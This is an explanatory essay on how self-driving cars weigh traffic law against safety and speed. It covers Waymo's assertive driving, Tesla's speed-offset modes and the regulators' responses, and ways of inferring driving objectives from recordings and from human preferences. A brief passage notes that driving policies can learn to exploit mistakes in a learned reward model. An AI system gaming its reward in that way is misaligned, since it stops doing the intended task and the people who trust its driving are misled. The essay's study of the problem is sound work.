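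Waymo's robotaxis were once known for their politeness. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, the reporter Katherine Bindley recalls that if one reached a four-way stop at the same moment as another car, it always let the other car go. In late 2025, Bindley reported in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* that Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic and that the company could not have expanded in busy San Francisco without the change. One regular passenger, who had once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture, now found the cars at least as agile as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other vehicles uncomfortably closely.

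Ludwick's main example is much like the delivery van in the first section. Drivers must not cross a double yellow line, but they must not obstruct traffic either. A person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck would go round it, and Waymo's cars now do too. On Ludwick's account, the car is choosing between two legal duties, which is a fair defence of crossing the line when the road is blocked.

But it does not cover much of what witnesses described. At a four-way stop with several lanes, one car set off alongside the vehicle next to it instead of waiting its turn, and seconds later it changed lanes without signalling. A man on a crosswalk said a car began to accelerate as soon as he passed in front of it. Neither car was clearing an obstruction. The second car may not have broken any rule, but it alarmed the pedestrian.

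In September 2025, two police officers looking for impaired drivers in San Bruno, California, saw a Waymo car opposite them make a U-turn at a sign that prohibited it. They pulled the car over, and a Waymo operator apologised through its speaker and promised to look into the violation. California police could not then cite a car without a driver, although a change in the law was coming. Waymo did not comment on particular violations, so it is unclear whether the car failed to read the sign or read it and turned anyway. If it failed to read the sign, assertive driving was not the cause of the violation.

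A San Francisco resident also told Bindley that a friend had seen a Waymo car slow down at an intersection without fully stopping. Waymo says it designs its cars to come to a full stop. If the account is accurate, the car did not behave as designed, whereas Tesla's cars had.

Waymo reported that its cars had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers did. That figure combines polite and assertive driving, so it cannot show which was safer.

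### Choosing a speed above the limit

Tesla lets American drivers choose how its supervised software behaves. Just Auto lists five modes, from Sloth, which drives below the speed limit, through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max, which exceeds it most aggressively. According to SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention*, Mad Max also changes lanes more often than Hurry. Choosing a mode is much like choosing the weights in an objective, except that the driver never sees how much risk each mode adds.

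NHTSA contacted Tesla about its Mad Max mode in October 2025 after drivers reported that cars using it could exceed speed limits. The agency said the person behind the wheel "is fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Earlier in October, the agency had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Tesla vehicles with FSD, prompted by dozens of reports of traffic violations and crashes.

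That division of responsibility does not work for a robotaxi, whose passenger is not driving. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and no crashes or injuries. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that NHTSA had not yet decided whether to open a full investigation. If the cars did speed, they may have failed to recognise that the zone was active, or their objective may have favoured a higher speed.

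In Europe, Tesla offers two other functions: "Speed Offset", which lets the car exceed the legal limit, and "Contextual Max Speed", which adjusts to the flow of traffic (Claims Journal, *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns*, 2026). The offset originally went up to 50 per cent. Tesla's defence, according to InsideEVs, is that the human driver is ultimately in control and can take over at any time. The Swedish Transport Administration objected that letting an automated system systematically exceed limits could weaken the law and reduce the safety benefits of automation (周, *自动驾驶可以超速？*, 2026). This objection holds whoever is legally responsible, because the software still sets the speed.

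Germany's transport ministry took a middle position, agreeing to speeds up to 10 per cent over the limit and conceding that small excesses can sometimes smooth traffic flow, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. In November 2026 the Dutch vehicle regulator approved Tesla's request to cut the maximum speed offset from 50 to 10 per cent, according to Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026). *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that the offset will return to zero whenever the car starts, so a driver has to choose to speed on each trip. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, had asked governments to reject both speed functions outright in its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). EU member states may vote on approving the system on 15 December, according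 to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

The size of the offset matters most on slow streets. In September 2026 a Belgian road safety group reported that FSD had exceeded the limit in most of the 30-kilometre-per-hour zones it tested around Brussels. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*, adds that the system tried to pass cyclists illegally. According to Machnig (2026), in *Tesla FSD*, the car recognised the zones but often drove at 44 kilometres per hour, just inside the old 50 per cent margin. According to a Claims Journal headline, however, the group found that the system often misreads limits. A lower offset would fix the speeding in zones the car recognises, but not speeding caused by misread limits.

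Suppose a child steps out 10 metres ahead of a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour just stops in time, but one travelling at 44 is still moving at about 37 when it hits the child.

### Is it safer to keep pace with traffic?

The argument for keeping pace with traffic is that differences in speed create conflicts. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles for *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. One argued that a car should adapt to the prevailing speed, even above the posted limit, when sticking to the limit would increase risk.

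A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a car drives at a motorway limit of 100 kilometres per hour while everyone else does 110, and the neighbouring lane has 20 cars per kilometre. About 200 cars an hour then overtake it, each with a small chance of misjudging a lane change or approaching too fast from behind. If the car did 110 too, hardly any would overtake it. The drivers queuing behind the slow Google car in the previous section had a similar reason to overtake.

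However, higher speed makes every kind of crash worse, including those that have nothing to do with overtaking. At 110 km/h, the motorway car has 21 per cent more kinetic energy than at 100 km/h, and when braking at 6 metres per second squared it needs about 78 metres to stop instead of 64.

A self-driving car that matches traffic also adopts other drivers' speeding as its standard. In European countries, 35 to 75 per cent of drivers exceed the limit on urban roads and 23 to 59 per cent do so on motorways, according to seminar conclusions published by the Global Road Safety Facility (2023). The conclusions cite an ETSC estimate that lowering the average speed on all EU roads by 1 kilometre per hour would save around 2,000 lives a year.

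Automated cars that obeyed the limit could produce such a fall. Suppose drivers average 55 in a 50 zone and a fifth of the cars become automated. If the automated cars keep to 50 instead of matching the traffic, the average drops to 54, and further if people slow down behind them. The ETSC estimate may not apply exactly, because a mixture of fast and slow cars causes more overtaking than a uniform reduction in speed would.

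Both arguments can be right, since one is about what is safest for a single car in traffic that is already speeding and the other is about how a whole fleet affects that traffic. The case for matching traffic speed is strongest on a busy motorway, where a slow car meets many faster ones. It is very weak near a school, where the main danger is to pedestrians and keeping pace with other cars doesn't protect them.

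### Passing a cyclist across a solid line

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues also asked their 18 experts, 12 from universities and 6 from industry, about a situation where the law and common practice conflict. The experts watched a video of an automated car behind a cyclist travelling at half the car's speed. It was illegal to cross the solid double yellow line, and no safe passing zone was in sight, but the opposite lane was empty. The passenger had to be on time for an important meeting.

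The researchers asked what would happen next and why, and separated predictions from opinions about what the car should do. The main reasons experts gave for expecting the car to stay behind were that its programming followed the law and that passing could be dangerous. Several predicted that a human driver would lose patience, take control and pass.

The only expert with a legal background was also the only one who explicitly said that the car should stay behind the cyclist. At least six said it should pass. They thought that following could frustrate the drivers behind, raise emissions and stress the cyclist. They accepted breaking the rule if the car left the cyclist enough room and the manoeuvre led to a better outcome for everyone on the road.

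The researchers inferred an order of priority from these answers. Safety came first. Efficiency, comfort, dealings with other road users and public acceptance came second. Obeying the law was important by default, with exceptions when it conflicted with the other goals. They recommend that a car depart from the law only if safety is "fully maintained".

The study is better evidence of how experts reason than of how many of them would break the rule. The questions about the video did not ask what the car should do, so the count includes only people who volunteered an opinion. The experts also formally ranked the interests of the passenger, the cyclist and the road policymaker, but the researchers left those rankings for a later paper.

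The experts also disagreed about which choice was safer. Some favoured staying behind, and others favoured passing because a slow car disrupts traffic. Even the expert who favoured matching traffic speed said that cars should obey the rules at roundabouts where human drivers routinely ignore them.

A follow-up shows how hard it is to turn this reasoning into a score. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, simulated a car behind a cyclist and compared four options: passing with a small, medium or large gap, or staying behind. Each option gets a score between 0 and 1 from the point of view of a policymaker, who wants the car in its lane, a driver, who wants to save time, and a cyclist, who wants space and does not want a car following for long. The total is

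score = B × (w₁ × policymaker + w₂ × driver + w₃ × cyclist)

The weights add up to 1. B is a balance factor that falls when the weights are unequal and reaches zero if anyone's weight is zero. With equal weights, passing with a small gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. With other weights, other options scored highest.

The formulas help explain why a close pass did so well. If distances are in metres, the policymaker's score is still 0.82 at the moment a car is one metre over the line, and passing half a metre closer than the cyclist would like lowers the cyclist's score by only about a tenth. But the driver's score falls to 0.37 when the car has been following for five seconds beyond the limit of the driver's patience. These settings make impatience count for far more than a lack of space, although the experts had put safety first. The balance factor cannot correct this,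 because it depends only on the weights and so multiplies the scores of all four options by the same number.

### Writing "only when safe" as a rule

A rule such as "depart from the law only when it is safe" needs a definition of "safe". Tesla attempted one with its seven conditions, but words in them such as "relevant" and "sufficient" still had to be defined with numbers.

"Safe" cannot mean without any risk. One of the experts pointed out that a car that had to avoid all risk might never move. A designer could instead set a maximum risk for each departure from the law, but the car would then take that much risk even to save one second at a stop sign. The risk limits in a rulebook have the same weakness.

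A stricter definition would let the car break a rule only if doing so is at least as safe as obeying it, so saving time could never justify extra danger. Suppose passing the cyclist carries a 1-in-20-million risk of serious injury, and each minute of following carries a 1-in-50-million risk because impatient drivers behind may try to pass both the car and the cyclist. The car should stay behind if the road widens within a minute, but passing is safer if the car would otherwise follow for three minutes.

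This definition would rule out the rolling stop in most cases, because stopping gives the car more time to detect people, and it would rule out speeding near schools. It doesn't settle how to weigh one person's risk against another's. Passing endangers the cyclist and anyone coming the other way, while following endangers the cyclist and the drivers behind. Adding up these risks assumes that it doesn't matter who bears them. The car must also estimate very small risks accurately enough to compare them.

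The delivery van is a harder case because waiting behind it is usually safer than driving into the oncoming lane. Under the strict definition, the car would wait ten minutes with a queue behind it, which is the passivity Waymo wanted to correct. Lawmakers can settle some of these cases in advance. One expert noted that British drivers may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 miles per hour, so the car only has to check the cyclist's speed and whether the way is clear.

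Where the law has no such exception, a designer could allow a small extra risk only when obeying the rule would block the road. The car would then not trade safety for time at empty junctions or in school zones. The designer would still have to decide how long a wait counts as a blocked road, and how much risk to oncoming drivers is acceptable to get past the obstruction.

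## Inferring the objective from how people drive

Drivers who come up behind a delivery van decide how long to wait and how much room to leave, though few could state the rule they follow. Recordings of many such decisions might therefore contain the trade-offs that designers find hard to write down. Imitation learning trains a policy on these recordings to copy the drivers. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards that would explain their behavior, and a planner then chooses actions to maximize those rewards.

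### Copying actions or inferring rewards

Behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a policy to give the highest possible probability to the actions drivers took in recorded scenes. Many planners instead learn to minimise the distance between their own trajectory and the recorded one. This training objective does not include collisions, so an error of half a metre towards a cyclist counts the same as one towards an empty verge.

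Small errors can also build up. A policy that drifts slightly towards the kerb reaches positions that few recorded drivers were in, so it has little to copy and its next action may be worse. Closed-loop imitation reduces this problem by letting the policy drive in simulation during training and correcting it when its driving stops resembling a human's.

Inferring a reward from how people drive takes more work than copying their actions, but it can generalise further. A policy trained to copy drivers learns what they did at particular junctions. With a reward that penalises left turns and miles of local road, a planner can find a route through streets that no recorded driver used.

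### The maximum-entropy model

People do not always choose the same option in the same situation, so a method that assumes perfect choices soon meets behaviour it cannot explain. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that better trajectories are more likely but not certain:

P(τ) = exp(G(τ)) ÷ Z

The model gives a trajectory τ the probability exp(G(τ))/Z, where the reward G(τ) is a weighted sum of the trajectory's attributes and Z is the sum of exp(G) over all the trajectories the driver could have taken. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.72 times as likely. Of all the probability distributions that match the average attributes of the drivers' trajectories, this one has the greatest entropy, meaning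 that it spreads probability most evenly, so it adds no preferences beyond those needed for the match.

The software finds the weights with a loop:

1. Average each attribute, such as travel time, over the recorded trajectories.
2. Use the current weights to calculate how likely each possible trajectory is.
3. Average the same attributes over the model's predictions.
4. Raise the weight of any attribute that drivers chose more of than the model predicted, and lower the weight of any they chose less of.
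5. Repeat until the two sets of averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues applied this to the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The model described each route by 22 attributes, such as miles of each type of road and numbers of left and right turns. On 7,403 trips kept out of training, the model's most likely route shared an average of 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72 per cent for a model that picked the fastest route, so the inferred weights captured something beyond speed. But only 53 per cent of the predicted routes matched at least 90 per cent of the actual route.

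### What one choice reveals about two weights

Suppose drivers can pass the van in two ways, one of which is 10 seconds quicker but half a metre closer, and three in four choose the quicker pass. The model makes the quicker pass three times as likely as the other, so its reward must be higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. If *a* is the reward for a second saved and *b* the reward for a metre of clearance, then

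10a − 0.5b = 1.10

This is one equation with two unknowns. All the weights in the table satisfy it, but they lead to very different predictions when the time saved is only 4 seconds.

| a, per second saved | b, per metre of clearance | Seconds that a metre is worth | Drivers predicted to choose a pass 4 seconds quicker and 0.5 m closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 61% |
| 0.37 | 5.13 | 14 | 25% |
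| 1.11 | 20 | 18 | 0.4% |

Observing that second choice would determine both *a* and *b*. If one driver in four takes the closer pass to save 4 seconds, then 4a − 0.5b = −1.10. Subtracting this from the first equation leaves 6a = 2.20, which gives the middle row. Observing a choice between two passes with the same clearance but different times would also work, because it would give *a* directly.

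Watching a thousand more drivers make the original choice would only make the figure of 1.10 more precise. Watching drivers decide whether to take a pass that is 20 seconds quicker and a metre closer would not help either, because it gives the same equation with every number doubled. It would, however, test the model's prediction that nine in ten drivers would take that pass.

The fitting loop returns weights even when the data don't determine them. If both weights start at zero and the loop learns from only the first choice, plain gradient steps end at about 0.110 for a second saved and −0.005 for a metre of clearance. These weights fit the data perfectly, but they slightly reward driving closer to the van.

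The size of the inferred weights also depends on how consistently people choose. If nine drivers in ten had taken the quicker pass, the difference in reward would be 2.20 instead of 1.10, either because drivers cared more or because they chose less randomly. The scale of the weights doesn't affect a planner that always picks the highest reward, since only their ratio changes its choice. The scale does matter when an engineer adds a crash penalty set by hand, because doubling the inferred weights halves the penalty's relative effect.

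### What the recordings leave out

Having several rewards that fit is harmless as long as the car faces the same choices as the recorded drivers. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a policy whose average attributes match the drivers' performs as well as the drivers did, whatever the weights on those attributes. The ambiguity causes trouble on new roads, where the weights in the table lead to different choices, and planning on new roads was the main reason to infer rewards.

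The model also cannot weight anything the recordings omit. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that taxi drivers weigh time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, but the attributes in their model described only roads and turns. The inferred penalty for a left turn therefore combines delay, danger and annoyance in one number. If a new traffic signal made a dangerous left turn safe but slow, the model could not show which part of the penalty had changed.

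Recordings also contain few crashes. At the average American crash rate given earlier, 100,000 miles of driving would contain about 0.2 crashes, and even at the much higher San Francisco rate, only six or seven. When nearly everyone avoids an outcome, their driving shows that its penalty is large but not how large. The indifference point (the crash risk at which driving is no better than staying parked) depends on the size of the crash penalty.

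The results also depend on which alternatives the software considers. Suppose it lists 20 slightly different ways to squeeze past the van and one way to wait. If all 21 have equal rewards, the model predicts that drivers will wait only once in 21 times. If drivers wait half the time, the model has to give waiting about 3 more points of reward than each way of passing, and part of that difference comes from how the engineer drew up the list.

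### Telling preferences from mistakes

The maximum-entropy model treats mistakes as random, with worse choices less likely than better ones, but some mistakes are systematic. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) models two cars meeting at a roundabout with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge gains, losses and probabilities. It first infers drivers' rewards with a maximum-entropy model, then fits a curve, with parameter γ, that converts real probabilities into the ones drivers act on. When γ is 1 there is no distortion. When γ is 0.6, people treat a 1 per cent chance as nearly 6 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 70 per cent.

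The model predicted drivers' decisions better than a rule based on time to collision, and about as well as a neural network that needed much more data. Sun and colleagues wanted to predict other drivers, and the distortion is worth keeping for that purpose. Someone using the model to write a car's objective would have to decide whether to correct the distortion as a mistake or keep it as a form of caution.

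Such a decision can reverse the car's choice. Suppose the drivers in the van example misjudge the gap, so that a pass half a metre closer seems only 30 centimetres closer. Both of their choices then fit *a* = 0.37 and *b* = 8.54, which makes a metre of clearance worth about 23 seconds instead of 14. A car that uses these weights but measures the gap accurately would take the wider pass, although most of the drivers took the closer one. The recordings fit both explanations equally well, however many drivers they include.

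Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward.

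A driver who always leaves a metre between the car and a van may want clearance and be good at getting it, may want to hit the van and always fail, or may want nothing and be following a habit. All three explanations predict the same driving. Without an assumption about the driver's competence, any policy a machine adopts could fall short of the best policy by at least half of the largest possible shortfall, because the driver's actual reward might be one under which that policy does badly.

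Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation, does not rule out empty explanations such as "the driver wants nothing and acts this way". Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any program that explains the driver's behaviour can also generate it, and a few more instructions turn that program into an empty explanation. Empty explanations are therefore nearly as short as the shortest one possible. Similarly, the explanation that a careful driver wants to crash but is incompetent at it takes only two added minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. They also conjecture that the explanation people would accept is much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify which habits are biases and how strong they are.

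Critics reply that the argument would count equally against physics. A list of everything that ever happened can always replace the laws of nature, yet scientists still find useful laws by looking for simple ones. The sensible explanation of a driver may be complicated, but it could still be the shortest way to generate the driver's behaviour, which is also complicated. The empty explanations would then be slightly longer because they need extra instructions. This is a fair objection to the conjecture, but it does not help much with the two minus signs. If a preference and its exact opposite differ in length by a few symbols, simplicity is a very weak reason to choose between them.

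Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. Engineers could build such assumptions into the software. The uncontroversial assumption that drivers do not want to crash rules out the incompetent crasher, but not the misjudged gap. To check for that, an engineer could ask drivers how wide they thought the gap was, but would have to assume they answered honestly.

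### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

Even a perfect model of how someone drives might not describe the ride that person wants. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, asked 15 students to drive in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode through some of the same situations in a car driven in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers did not tell the students that one style was their own, and changed the scenery and smoothed the steering to make their style harder to recognise.

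On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive driving style than their own. Yet on each task, 80 to 93 per cent preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, and 46 to 67 per cent were wrong about which style was closest. One participant complained that the car left more room than they would have, but the car was replaying that participant's own driving.

The preference for caution depended on the situation. Participants clearly preferred it when the car changed lanes around a slow vehicle with another approaching fast, and when it stopped at a light before turning left. In another lane-changing task, participants had driven very defensively, and on average they chose a style more aggressive than their own. The sample was small and young, the simulator did not move, and participants could choose only among the four styles. The study is still good evidence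 that a car should not simply copy its owner's driving. Passengers' comparisons of rides, like those in this study, are another source of data for an objective (see the next section).

### Waymo's early test of imitation with reward

One response to the gaps in driving data is to keep imitation for ordinary driving and add a reward for what the recordings rarely show. An influential early test came from researchers at Waymo and Google, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, divided into ten-second scenes, and trained a policy to maximise

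expected total reward + λ × log-probability of the drivers' actions

The weight λ sets how much imitation counts. Both terms guide the policy in familiar scenes, and the reward dominates in scenes unlike the recordings. The reward depended only on the car's distance from other vehicles and from the road's edge. The vehicle part was zero when the car was more than a metre from other vehicles and fell by one point for each metre closer. The road part fell as the car came within a metre of the edge, down to −2 for a car a metre or more off the road.

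Lu and colleagues trained each method on the most difficult tenth of the scenes. To identify these scenes, a separate model estimated how likely an existing planner was to have a collision or near miss in each one.

| Training method | Failures in hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the recorded driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
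| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined policy had 38 per cent fewer failures (collisions or departures from the road) than closed-loop imitation. In one scene, the imitation policy hit a pedestrian getting out of a double-parked car, while the combined policy left enough room. Across all scenes, though, the combined policy was no safer than closed-loop imitation and covered less distance. Its reward did not include progress. In a further experiment, adding a small progress term recovered much of the distance without much loss of safety, but a large one made driving worse.

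The kinds of failure also changed. The researchers classified 40 failures from each method. With the reward, the car left the road in 2, compared with 8 for imitation, and clipped something with its side in 8 instead of 16. But it strayed into another lane in 7, compared with none for imitation. The reward had no term for lanes. Other vehicles also hit the car in 15 failures instead of 6. These vehicles replayed their recorded movements and could not react when the car departed from the recording, so some of those 15 collisions would probably not have happened in real traffic.

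### Imitation and reward in 2025 and 2026

Many recent systems still learn to drive by imitation and then improve by trial and reward. In *CLEAR*, Shi, Cai and colleagues at Qualcomm (2026) trained a planner on 3.1 million samples of expert driving and tested it in the CARLA simulator on routes one to two kilometres long, where it failed every route. They then froze most of the network and trained a small addition to correct its planned path and speed, using a reward scheme much like CaRL's that rewards progress and ends the drive after a collision. After 100 million simulated samples, the driving score rose from 18 to 40 out of 100 and the car completed a quarter of the routes successfully.

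Shi and colleagues also tested a version built on the same vision-language model as SimLingo, an earlier system trained only by imitation. On a second benchmark, made up of short, dangerous scenes, its overall score was barely higher than SimLingo's, at 85.9 against 85.1. Success at giving way rose from 53 to 69 per cent, but success at obeying traffic signs fell from 83 to 68 per cent, and the comfort score fell slightly. The planner had evidently learned some things from imitation that training with the reward did not preserve.

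Developers often limit such losses by keeping the policy close to the recordings while it learns from the reward. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) adds up penalties for collisions, jerk and squared distance from the expert's trajectory. A further penalty grows as the policy's probabilities diverge from those of the imitation-trained model, which also makes errors in the reward harder to exploit. *Apollo World* (2026) constrains the policy even more tightly. Its reward penalises collisions, poor clearance, slow progress and departure from the recorded motion. Training continues to imitate drivers' actions, with a weight of 0.5, and the positions they reached, with a weight of 0.1. It also separately penalises departures from the earlier policy.

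Combining an imitation term with a reward again requires weights set by hand. A large weight on imitation preserves drivers' unwritten courtesy and smoothness, but also their rolling stops and speeding. A small weight lets the reward correct bad habits, but good ones may be lost too. Tests in *PerlAD* (2026) suggest that rewarding closeness to the recorded driving is not enough. A planner trained with only that reward scored poorly, and its score improved with each term added for avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and making progress.

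*IRL-VLA* (2025) replaces the simulator with a learned model that estimates the reward of each trajectory. Training takes much less computation because the software does not have to render camera images, but the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes as well as any flaws in the reward.

Waymo now depends much less on recordings of people driving. According to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company once relied heavily on manual driving data, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. An AI system called the Critic flags poor driving by the fleet, and Waymo generates better alternatives to use as training data. The Critic also provides feedback for reinforcement learning in simulation. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic looks for problems with safety, traffic law, smoothness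 and comfort, and a separate system in the car checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

The more a car learns from its own corrected driving, the more its trade-offs come from the Critic's criteria for improvement. Waymo does not explain in either post how the Critic weighs a delay against a jolt or a close pass.

### Inferring limits instead of rewards

Drivers may treat some things as fixed limits, not as things to trade against time. Someone who never passes within 30 centimetres of a cyclist might not do so even to save an hour. In *DRIVE*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to infer such limits from drone recordings of traffic. They modelled the probability of each small change in a car's position and speed as proportional to exp(−φ), where φ is the cost of the change, so common movements get a low cost and rare ones a high cost. A planner then looks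 for the quickest route on which φ never exceeds 0.05, within ordinary limits on speed, acceleration and distance from the car in front.

The planner broke the learned limit in 0.0 per cent of steps, so it obeyed φ. But because φ also defined what counted as a violation, this is not evidence that φ matches what drivers consider unacceptable. A model that permitted everything would get the same score. The published training formula does little to prevent such a model, because it treats the term that makes the probabilities add up to 1 as a constant. Taken literally, the formula is optimized by a φ of zero everywhere. In the maximum-entropy model, the comparison with predicted averages rules this out. A better test would be to show people movements just inside and just outside the learned limit and ask which are acceptable.

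Inferring limits is also difficult because rarity alone does not distinguish a manoeuvre that drivers would refuse to make from one they have had little reason to make. Drivers seldom enter a junction on red to let an ambulance through, so a model trained on ordinary traffic may classify the manoeuvre as forbidden. They also seldom drive at walking pace past a row of parked cars, although doing so is safe and legal.

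## Learning the objective from people's judgements

Recordings of driving contain only the manoeuvres that drivers made. To learn how people judge other manoeuvres, engineers can show them two drives and ask which is better. People can often answer even when they could not perform the manoeuvre themselves or give it a sensible score. Software then fits a reward function to the answers, and engineers use it to train the car. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

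### From choices to a reward

Most systems link choices to rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies it to driving, with annotators choosing the more ethically appropriate of two simulated drives. If G(A) and G(B) are the total rewards of drives A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(G(B) − G(A)))

Suppose the current reward function gives 2 points to a wide pass around the delivery van and 1 point to a tight one. The model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer the wide pass. A gap of 3 points would raise this to 95 per cent, and equal rewards would give 50. During training, each answer adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is 0.31 for the wide pass and 1.31 for the tight one. The software adjusts the reward function to minimise the total penalty.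 If nine people in ten choose the wide pass, the best gap is ln 9, or about 2.2 points.

This is the maximum-entropy model from the previous section with only two trajectories to choose from, and it has a similar ambiguity, because adding the same number to both rewards doesn't change the model's predictions. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparing whole clips also doesn't identify the reward for each step. If people prefer a clip in which the car brakes early and then leaves plenty of room, either action could be the reason. The researchers therefore ask people to label their reasons as well, and train the model to predict those labels.

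### Choosing informative questions

In the previous section, watching more drivers make the same choice could not separate how much drivers value time from how much they value clearance. An engineer who writes the questions can include one that separates the two.

Suppose a metre of clearance is worth between 0 and 40 seconds to a passenger, with every value equally likely. The software could ask whether the passenger would accept half a metre less clearance to save one second. Only someone who values a metre at under 2 seconds would agree, so the answer will probably be no, which rules out only a twentieth of the range. If the offer is to save 10 seconds instead, the threshold is 20 seconds, and either answer rules out half the range. For a passenger whose true value is 14 seconds, four questions that each halve the remaining range narrow it to between 12.5 and 15 seconds.

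*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) extended this idea to several weights at once. Every possible set of weights is a point in a space, and each answer about which of two trajectories is better makes some regions of that space less plausible. The software generates the pair of trajectories for which the answer should remove the most volume. In simulated driving, this method found the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not generate their own trajectories. The halving example assumes reliable answers, but a passenger who finds two drives about equally good may pick one at random.

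The questions also depend on the attributes and drives researchers start with. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) used seven attributes, including speed, distance from other cars and distance from the centre of the lane. The researchers combined 19 plausible reward functions with 40 traffic situations to make about 7,000 questions, each comparing two drives that were optimal under different rewards. They left out reward functions that encouraged crashing, so the answers probably contained little information about how bad people think a crash is.

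If people care about something outside the list, no set of weights on the listed attributes will capture it. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) uses a neural network to learn an extra attribute from people's comparisons. Adding this attribute predicted people's choices in a driving task better than using the hand-written attributes alone, but a learned attribute is harder to interpret than a hand-written one such as "distance to the next car".

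### Waymo's rater feedback score

Waymo used ratings instead of simple comparisons for its 2025 end-to-end driving challenge. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset of 4,021 twenty-second scenes of rare situations, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. For each rated scene, a model generated up to 64 five-second trajectories. Software reduced these to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12, from which a trained rater picked three and scored each from 0 to 10.

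Each trajectory started with 10 points. Raters deducted 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. They could deduct more when several faults occurred together. These deductions are weights, so the ratings already contain trade-offs that Waymo chose. Taken literally, the deductions make one safety fault as bad as unnecessary braking plus inefficiency. A trajectory with a single safety fault still scores 8, above the 6 that Waymo treats as the minimum for a safe and feasible drive.

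No one has rated the trajectory that a planner produces in the challenge, so the benchmark compares its positions after three and five seconds with those of the three rated trajectories. For a car travelling at 11 metres per second or more, the trajectory gets a rated trajectory's full score at three seconds if it is within 1 metre to the side and 4 metres along the road. Beyond that the score falls quickly. A trajectory 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10 gets 10 × 0.1^0.2, or about 6.3. The benchmark takes the best match at each time, averages the two scores and raises any result below 4 to 4.

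The margins shrink at low speed, but at 5 metres per second the sideways margin is still 69 centimetres. If raters gave 10 to a pass that left 60 centimetres beside the van, a trajectory that scraped the van could also score 10. The minimum score of 4 also means that a planner that copies a drive rated 1 gets the same score as one that finds a sensible manoeuvre unlike any of the three rated drives.

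The score still measures something that distance from the recorded drive does not. Among 19 entries, the two measures were only weakly related, and some planners that stayed close to the recordings scored badly with raters.

In *Poutine*, Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) first trained the winning planner to imitate 94 hours of driving, then used the rater feedback score as a reward on 479 rated scenes. The second stage raised its score on the official test from 7.91 to 7.99, a small gain from very little data. Imitation accounted for most of the performance. On a separate set of scenes, the planner scored 8.12 before any training on ratings, compared with 8.13 for the trajectories that Waymo's vehicles actually drove.

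### Tuning a planner directly on preferences

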